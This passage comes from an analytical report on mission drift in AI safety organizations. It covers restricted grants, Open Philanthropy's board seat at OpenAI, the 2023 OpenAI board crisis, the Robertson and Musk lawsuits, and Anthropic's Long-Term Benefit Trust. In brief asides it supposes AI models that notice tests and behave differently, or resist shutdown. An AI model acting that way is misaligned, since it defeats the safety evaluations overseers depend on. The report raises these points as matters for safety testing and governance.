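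A restricted grant controls only how its own money is spent, so an organization can still move its other money away from the funder's purpose. Suppose the institute has $2 million in unrestricted money and spends half of it on loss of control. A foundation then adds $1 million for loss of control only. The head of policy can spend the new money as promised and move the old $1 million to papers on chips. The foundation gets an accurate report, but the institute spends no more on loss of control than before, and that work's share of the budget has fallen from a half to a third. While the grant lasts, it does guarantee at least $1 million for loss of control. To detect the shift, the foundation would have to ask for the whole budget by subject.

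Vague wording weakens the restriction further. A grant for "risks from advanced AI" would cover work on chip exports if the official could argue that rivalry with China makes an accident more likely, which is a reasonable argument.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, which could have led to a restricted grant. The foundation instead proposed general support along with a seat on OpenAI's board. It expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, and less from the money.

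### Short renewals

A funder can leave when a fixed-term grant ends without accusing anyone. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, with an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end. It planned to ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risks from advanced AI, or whether the foundation's involvement was helping it become one, and how far the two still agreed on the main issues.

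Those are good questions for detecting drift, though the foundation didn't describe them that way. It hoped to move OpenAI towards its own priorities, which is different from holding an organization to its original purpose. The answers don't seem to be public.

By the end of the term, Open Philanthropy could hardly have put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to withdraw its money. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, a hundred times the foundation's annual payment. Open Philanthropy had taken some comfort in OpenAI's other sources of money, because it often hesitates to supply too large a share of a group's budget. That caution protects a recipient from depending on one funder, but it also reduces the funder's influence.

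A small AI safety institute is usually in the opposite position, since it might have to close if it lost its main foundation's funding. The foundation may therefore hesitate to threaten to withdraw that funding over a gradual shift towards work on chips. It could instead reduce the next grant and explain why. Without an explanation, the institute may conclude that it needs to publish more.

Three years is also long enough for two rounds of hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes another grant from that year, of $3.75 million, also for three years. There is no clear public sign that the foundation chose this term to prevent drift. With one-year grants, a funder would notice a change sooner, but the institute would spend much of each year preparing for the next funding decision, and staff would have more reason to favour work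 with results they could count by then.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

A funder with a seat on the board can see plans before the organization carries them out, which grant reports and renewal reviews don't allow. Under the 2017 agreement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

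The foundation paid so much because it thought that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky good information but made it harder for outsiders to trust him as an independent check on OpenAI.

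Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the foundation was giving OpenAI the benefit of its reputation, as well as money, in return for a board seat. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI also gained a public endorsement from a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. If he was right, the arrangement could have made drift harder for outsiders to notice, because they might assume the foundation was watching.

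Karnofsky later described the seat as lasting a few years. In early 2018, after Musk left, OpenAI listed four directors, Karnofsky and three founders, so he could try to persuade the founders but couldn't outvote them. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, during the three-year grant. There seems to be no public record of how he voted on it, and he may have supported it, since the founders believed that donations would never pay for the computing power they needed.

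An anonymous commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* credited Open Philanthropy's director on the OpenAI board with making room for safety and governance concerns and urging the other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter also warned, rightly, that it is very hard to show what any one director changed. A foundation could therefore pay for a seat, use it conscientiously and still be unable to tell whether it had made a difference.

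A donor's seat also ends when the donor leaves. (Anthropic, the AI company that the Amodeis later helped to found, gives a separate trust the power to choose directors.)

### The board crisis of November 2023

By November 2023 Karnofsky was no longer a director. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET, was on the board, along with the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's co-founder and scientist Ilya Sutskever, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman as directors. Four days later it agreed to take Altman back.

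After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This finding, from the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, conflicts with the view that a safety-minded board tried and failed to defend the mission. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

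Two of the new directors had overseen the review and had an interest in closing the matter. The distinction between trust and safety may be less sharp than the summary suggests, because directors who can't rely on what a chief executive tells them can't easily check whether the organization is keeping to its purpose, whichever caused the quarrel.

OpenAI's board had formal authority over the company and used it, but didn't foresee that this would be destabilizing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, other people held much of the real authority. A funder with a board seat at a ten-person institute has the same problem on a smaller scale if legislators will take calls only from the head of policy.

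### Did the new directors change OpenAI's priorities?

OpenAI announced Altman's return on 29 November with an initial board of three. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, the chair and a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Fortune called the new board more favourable to Altman.

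In March 2024, Altman rejoined OpenAI's board along with three new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Fidji Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI stressed their experience leading global organizations and dealing with regulators. They were close to the kind of senior recruit that worries people in AI safety, but their careers don't show how they ranked the risk of losing control of AI.

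The January 2026 court order makes it possible to set their arrival against OpenAI's commercial turn:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Brockman writes privately that he and Sutskever want a for-profit structure |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| February 2022 | Altman shares restructuring plans with Microsoft; one aim is to end the nonprofit's formal control |
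| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join the board |
| March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join |
| September 2025 | OpenAI and Microsoft sign a nonbinding agreement about turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation |

Most of the change happened before any of these directors joined. The idea of ending the nonprofit's control was at least 21 months old when Taylor and Summers arrived. The people who pushed for a commercial structure were founders, so a rule against recruiting outsiders wouldn't have stopped them.

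The new directors may still have mattered, because a board that distrusted Altman might have refused the restructuring. But the restructuring did not go as far as he wanted in 2022. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, OpenAI's charitable foundation still formally controls the new corporation, but in practice OpenAI has become a profit-seeking enterprise. The directors may deserve some credit for preserving that formal control, or Musk's lawsuit may have left them little choice.

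OpenAI's case also doesn't fit the definition of drift well. The leaders had authority over the structure and announced the subsidiary publicly, though they didn't tell Musk how high they had set the cap on investors' profits or that they had moved nearly all the intellectual property. When Altman shared an earlier commercial plan with Microsoft in 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans".

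### Robertson v. Princeton

A donor who discovers mission drift too late to prevent it can go to court. The most expensive attempt covered here involved a gift that had seemed very well protected. In 1961 Marie Robertson gave $35 million to create a foundation supporting the graduate programme of Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), the founding certificate described a place to prepare for "careers in government service", with particular emphasis on international affairs. The donor's family chose three of the foundation's seven directors and the university chose four, because federal tax law required the university to have control.

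Robertson's husband, Charles, chaired the board for about 20 years, until shortly before his death in 1981. Ollwerther reports in *Robertson lawsuit settled* that Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, thought such a foundation works well while the donor is there to explain what he meant. After Charles died, his son William spoke for the family. Tilghman thought William had begun to reinterpret his father's wishes, while William thought the university had abandoned them.

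The board's first disputed vote came in 2002, when it decided to hand its investments to professional managers. Members of the family sued that July, seeking to take the foundation's money elsewhere. They argued, among other things, that Princeton didn't take seriously enough the goal of preparing students for work in the federal government, especially in international relations. Princeton replied that its school led the country in placing graduates in first jobs in government and nonprofits. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the gift was for government and Princeton's claim also counted nonprofit jobs.

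In October 2007 the judge issued seven preliminary rulings. According to Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *News Archive*, he judged the university's duty towards its mission by the more flexible principles of corporate law rather than the strict standards of trust law. He would defer to the directors unless the family could show a conflict of interest or spending that the certificate did not allow, according to Princeton University's *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit* (2007). He would cut off Princeton's access to the money only in "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances".

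He also barred some of the older complaints because the accounts had disclosed the spending every year. Two of the plaintiffs had sat on the foundation's board since 1974 and 1982, and Princeton pointed out that neither had objected to its spending before the lawsuit. So a funder who sits on the board and doesn't object to the spending may weaken any later case.

The family also won a ruling, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Princeton faces trial on charges of violating donor intent*, that it would be disloyal for the university to conceal information showing that an expense didn't qualify. The court left open for trial whether Princeton had concealed anything.

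The two sides announced a settlement in December 2008, six weeks before the trial was due to start. According to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the foundation would dissolve and Princeton alone would control the endowment, for the same purpose "as understood and interpreted by Princeton". The foundation's money would cover $40 million of the family's legal costs and provide $50 million, plus interest, for a new charity that prepared students for government service.

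The endowment was worth just over $900 million that June, so the new charity received less than 6% of it. Princeton put its own legal costs at more than $40 million. Together the two sides spent over $80 million on the dispute, much of it from the gift. Because they settled, no court ruled on whether the school had drifted from its purpose.

Few donors to AI policy groups could afford a lawsuit like this. A foundation that gave an institute $1 million would spend more than that on lawyers long before a trial, and the institute would probably close before then.

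### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and sued in August 2024, arguing that it had broken the terms of his gifts by becoming a closed, profit-seeking company. Long before trial, the case had narrowed to whether his donations had created a charitable trust, the kind of question a restricted grant is meant to settle. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was inclined to keep OpenAI's business under the nonprofit's control if they had. If they hadn't, Musk would have no standing to challenge OpenAI's restructuring plan.

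Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. In January 2026 the judge found enough evidence on both sides for a trial to decide whether he had. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor can't enforce a charitable trust, even though Musk had given through intermediaries that legally owned the money. California's attorney general had already refused to let him sue in the state's name, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), so he needed the right to enforce the trust himself.

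The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day. The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no ruling on an appeal.

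Donors therefore still don't know whether a court would have treated OpenAI's change as a breach. The January ruling is encouraging for those who want the right to sue, though it is one trial judge's reading of Californian law. The verdict shows that donors can lose by suing too late. The limit is three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Under the January order, the period for fraud begins when the donor discovers the facts or has enough warning to discover them.

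That rule makes drift hard to challenge, because drift has no clear starting date. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he couldn't have seen the full extent until 2023. Suppose a donor funds an institute's work on loss of control in 2027, and its annual reports list two papers on chips in 2028, five in 2029 and twelve in 2032. A donor who sues in 2033 may be told that the 2028 or 2029 report gave enough warning, but one who sues in 2029 has only a few papers to cite as evidence. Donors would do better to put their conditions in writing, read the reports each year and object in writing to the first change they dislike.

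### What control costs

Tight control by funders may drive away the people an institute most wants to hire. A former official with fifteen years' experience probably has other offers, and may turn down a job with twelve months of funding and a donor who attends staff meetings. Those who accept might be the candidates with the fewest alternatives. Nobody seems to have measured this in AI policy. Recruits who accept may also put in less effort, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for people who expect to be overruled.

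A think tank also needs legislators to believe that it reaches its conclusions independently. When Politico questioned Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, both CSET and RAND answered that their funders had no say over their findings. That answer would have been much less convincing if the foundation's director had sat on their boards and overseen their work, as Karnofsky did at OpenAI. A restricted grant does less damage to a think tank's credibility if it specifies only the question to be studied. A foundation can pay for a study of whether AI systems will resist shutdown, but if it pays for a study meant to show that they will, a sceptical committee can reasonably ignore the result.

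An enforceable condition does the most harm when the original purpose was wrong. At its launch, OpenAI stressed that AI should be distributed widely. Open Philanthropy disagreed in 2017, arguing that some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure to prevent accidents or misuse, and noted with approval that OpenAI had since moved toward this view. If Musk had attached such a condition requiring OpenAI to publish its technology, a court might have made it keep publishing even after people worried about catastrophe came to see publication as dangerous.

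An AI policy group faces the same risk, and AI changes far faster than government careers did after 1961. A grant written in 2023 to study chatbots could keep staff on that work in 2026, when they ought to be testing agents that act on their own. The funder can also be wrong, or its interests can change, and an institute that follows the funder's wishes will then drift too.

Funders can reduce this drawback by letting an organization change its purpose easily, provided it does so openly. The grant agreement could let the institute propose a new purpose at any time, require the board to explain its reasons in writing, and give the funder 60 days to agree or take back the unspent money. The former official could still argue for moving the whole programme to chips, but would have to persuade the board and the funder before it moved.

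## Who guards the mission at Anthropic, and does it matter who they are?

A donor who protects a mission eventually dies, leaves or runs out of money. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave the job to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose their own successors and can elect most of the company's directors. The first trustees included people from AI safety and effective altruism, but the newer ones are known for their work in national security, law, economics and physics. Anthropic sells AI, so it isn't an AI safety organization as this report has used the term so far, but the newer trustees look a lot like senior recruits.

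### What the trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits alongside a stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that this legal form lets directors consider the public interest but gives the public no way to remove them. The trust is meant to make directors accountable to the public.

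The trust holds a single share with no claim on profits, which carries the right to elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing for Anthropic's share offering explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise executives, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares.

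Anthropic's trust has five seats. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote. They consult Anthropic about the choice.

The company's seven co-founders hold their own special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. They also have some influence over one of the trust's four seats. A board committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report on the offering. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, as KSL's *Who controls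 powerful AI?* notes. So the trust can fill only three of the seven seats on its own, one short of a majority.

Outsiders can't tell how secure even these powers are, because the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large. In October 2026, loops read the company's charter, found no such override, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, also described the terms as undisclosed. The offering documents revealed a few more rules, but the full agreement still seems to be unpublished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together could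 overrule the trust.

An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and announce any change to the trust's powers. The post objected to the secrecy. It didn't insist on a powerful trust, and accepted that other groups might need some power over it. The objection seems right, since the public has little reason to trust a safeguard that insiders can remove without telling anyone.

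### How the membership changed

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had worked on catastrophic risk from AI. Only one of the five is still a trustee:

| Trustee | Joined | Background | Trustee in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Chief executive of RAND; first director of CSET | No |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | No |
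| Zachary Robinson | 2023 | Head of Effective Ventures in the United States | No |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 | Head of Evidence Action, a global development charity | No |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell | Yes, as chair |
| Richard Fontaine | June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Yes |
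| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Early 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | No |
| Ben Bernanke | July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | October 2026 | Harvard physicist | Yes |

The specialists left, and their replacements had high standing in other fields, which is roughly what people who worry about senior recruits would predict. Two of the current four also have ties to national security. One of them, Stubbs, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology.

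Anthropic's explanations for the appointments also fit the worry, because they concern competitiveness more than preventing loss of control. When Fontaine joined, chief executive Dario Amodei said in Anthropic's announcement that he had long believed democratic nations must keep their lead in responsible AI development. Welcoming Cuéllar in a statement published by Anthropic, Shah talked about geopolitical competition and the balance of power between nations.

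But Amodei's remark also suggests that Fontaine didn't bring this priority to the company. A founder already held it, and the trust then chose someone whose experience suited it. As with Beaumont at the British institute, the appointment may have resulted from the company's direction rather than caused it. People leave boards for many reasons, and annual terms make leaving easy, so five departures in about three years don't show that anyone was pushed out.

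Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a senior post has a reason not to annoy the executives who could offer one, and a ban on equity doesn't remove that incentive. Requiring trustees to wait two years before working for the company would help. If the trust agreement contains any waiting period, it evidently didn't prevent this move.

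### The directors

By October 2026 the trust had elected three of the directors then serving: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors and later worked in Donald Trump's White House. That the trust chose Liddell is something loops inferred by elimination. A fourth director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in late October. There is no clear public sign that the trust has filled it since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. One trustee seat was also vacant when the company filed its final prospectus.

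The empty board seat matters because it leaves the trust's directors with three votes out of six. The other three directors are the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the offering, Dario Amodei could decide a split vote on whether to delay a model. The trust could restore its majority by electing one more director, though the empty seat may be the one that needs the committee's approval.

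### The complaint about who they are

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives critics some support. It describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees built a career in AI safety.

The same is true of the directors the trust elected. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he knows a lot about testing dangerous products before selling them, but a drug can't notice a test and behave differently, as an AI model might. If executives told the committee that a new model had passed every safety test, a specialist in loss of control would probably ask whether the model could tell it was being tested. Narasimhan might ask too, but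 only after learning that the question matters.

Zachary Robinson's reasoning about Effective Ventures suggests that Anthropic's trustees should share its mission, because they choose who will weigh the company's profits against everyone else's safety.

All this is evidence about reputations rather than beliefs. Fontaine said when he joined that companies must consider AI's implications for "everything we care about". Bernanke called the range of possible outcomes enormous. Neither statement mentions AI systems escaping human control, but people rarely set out their full views in a press release, and Bernanke may have read about alignment without saying so publicly. The trust presumably asked its candidates what they thought about the risk, and it could publish those questions without embarrassing anyone.

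### The case for judgement and independence

When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it emphasized its trustees' range of expertise and their independence from management and investors. Daniela Amodei praised Bernanke's judgement and his experience in steering an economy through a crisis. She made a similar case for Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. She said he follows the evidence even when it contradicts the prevailing view in his field.

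There is a good argument for appointing trustees from outside alignment research. Trustees choose directors and judge their performance, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve has more practice at both than most alignment researchers. Anthropic already employs many people who work on loss of control, but it may have fewer who have seen a large institution fail under pressure.

Outsiders may also be more independent. The AI safety field is small, and its members share houses, employers and funders, as Open Philanthropy disclosed when it took its seat at OpenAI. A specialist who becomes a trustee might have old friends among the founders or hope for Anthropic's money one day, while Bernanke doesn't need their friendship or the money. If he resigned in protest, newspapers around the world would report it, and shareholders would want to know why. That threat could give him more authority than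 the trust's formal powers do.

The threat works only if he notices something worth resigning over. Trustees with other full-time jobs have to get most of their information from the company they are supposed to check. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar problem. The trust has formal power over the directors, but the executives know far more. Anthropic's worried employees don't fully solve this problem, because they report to those executives. Some forum commenters have suggested that the trust hire its own staff whom Anthropic can't dismiss. Two or three good analysts might help the current trustees more than replacing one of them with a specialist would.

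Who the trustees are will probably matter more once the founders have gone. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share disappears when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. By that time the trustees could be several rounds of appointments away from those the board chose in 2023. If each group prefers successors like itself, a small difference in priorities now could persist or grow.

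### The limits on military use

Anthropic's conduct offers some evidence about its priorities. The company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The next month an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

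Anthropic kept the limits despite some harm to itself, even though Fontaine had been a trustee for more than a year when the appeals court ruled. If trustees and directors with national security backgrounds were making the company more obedient to the Pentagon, it would probably have dropped the limits. This is modest evidence against the fear that a former official will bring the government's priorities to the company.

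Anthropic's position on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is much weaker evidence of how it would handle loss of control, because a company can be admirably firm about one risk and careless about another. Mass surveillance is a form of misuse. Autonomous weapons are closer to loss of control, since a weapon that chooses its own targets can go wrong without anyone intending it, but an army could keep humans in charge of every weapon and still lose control of a much more capable system elsewhere.

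### The reply on pacing

The proposals for slowing AI development are more directly relevant to loss of control. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

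Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A company could then make its models much more capable without getting closer to the limit.

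These are reasonable objections to a yardstick, and publishing the figures was useful. A suspicious reader could still suspect that the company is finding fault with the details of a limit it would prefer to avoid. Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing gives that suspicion some support. In his summary, Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company but would take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry did. He adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

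Slowing down alone might achieve little if competitors carried on, so insisting on an agreement isn't proof of bad faith. Anthropic's actions over the next few months should be more informative than the reply. The objections will look sincere if Anthropic proposes a better measure and a limit that would bind it, but not if it is still explaining the flaws of perplexity in a year.

### What the trust had to do with it

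This conduct tells us little about the trustees, because the same public refusal could have come about in several ways. The trustees may have told the executives to hold firm against the Pentagon and threatened to replace directors who gave way. They may have urged a compromise that the founders ignored. Or they may have heard about the decision after the founders had made it.

The refusal is only weak evidence of how much Anthropic's trustees care about the mission. Suppose a refusal was 90% likely if they care a great deal and 80% likely if they care little, because the founders would probably have refused anyway. Someone who started with even odds on which kind of trustees Anthropic has should then be only about 53% confident that they are the committed kind. These numbers are invented, but any two similar probabilities would give nearly the same result.

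The reply on pacing is weak evidence against the trust for the same reason. A co-founder wrote it, and there is no public record that the trustees approved it, objected to it or discussed it. The trust's one clearly visible failing is that it left a board seat empty for at least five months, and even that could reflect a careful search or a disagreement with the board's committee.

### What would show drift at the trust

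Drift can only be judged against a reasonably precise founding purpose. Anthropic's recorded purpose, developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, could justify almost anything an AI company does. The 2023 announcement is a little more specific. It gave two examples of what the trust might ensure: that leaders have reasons to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, and that they secure those models well enough to resist attacks by foreign states. A review of drift could start from these examples.

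The best evidence of drift would be a record of the trustees' safety objections. Suppose that in 2024 trustees asked the company to postpone a model's release until it had tested whether the model would resist shutdown, and the executives agreed. If trustees in 2027 heard about a similar gap in testing and let the release go ahead without discussion, that would suggest drift, particularly if nobody had found a reason to think the test unnecessary. Counting objections would be misleading, since a company that fixes problems early gives its trustees less to object to. The record would also have to include what the trustees knew at the time.

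It should also cover which trustees stayed. Because terms last one year, the other trustees can drop a troublesome colleague by not reappointing them, and the public will see only a polite announcement. If two trustees objected about loss of control and neither served another term, while those who raised no objections did, the trust would need to explain why.

Financial pressure will test Anthropic's mission harder than anything has so far. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The company raised more than that in the offering, so it could afford to delay a release, but its executives would still feel pressure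 to go ahead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that employees and investors helped to reverse the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman within four days. Anthropic's trustees might face similar opposition if the directors they appointed blocked a profitable model.

The trust could publish a short report each year listing the objections that trustees raised, what the company did about them and any changes to the trust's own rules. A trustee who withdrew an objection could explain why. Bernanke and Stubbs have both spent years defending their conclusions in public, so this should be a reasonable request. The trust couldn't publish everything, because executives would stop speaking frankly if newspapers printed their remarks, and some safety findings could help attackers. It could delay publishing some details where necessary.
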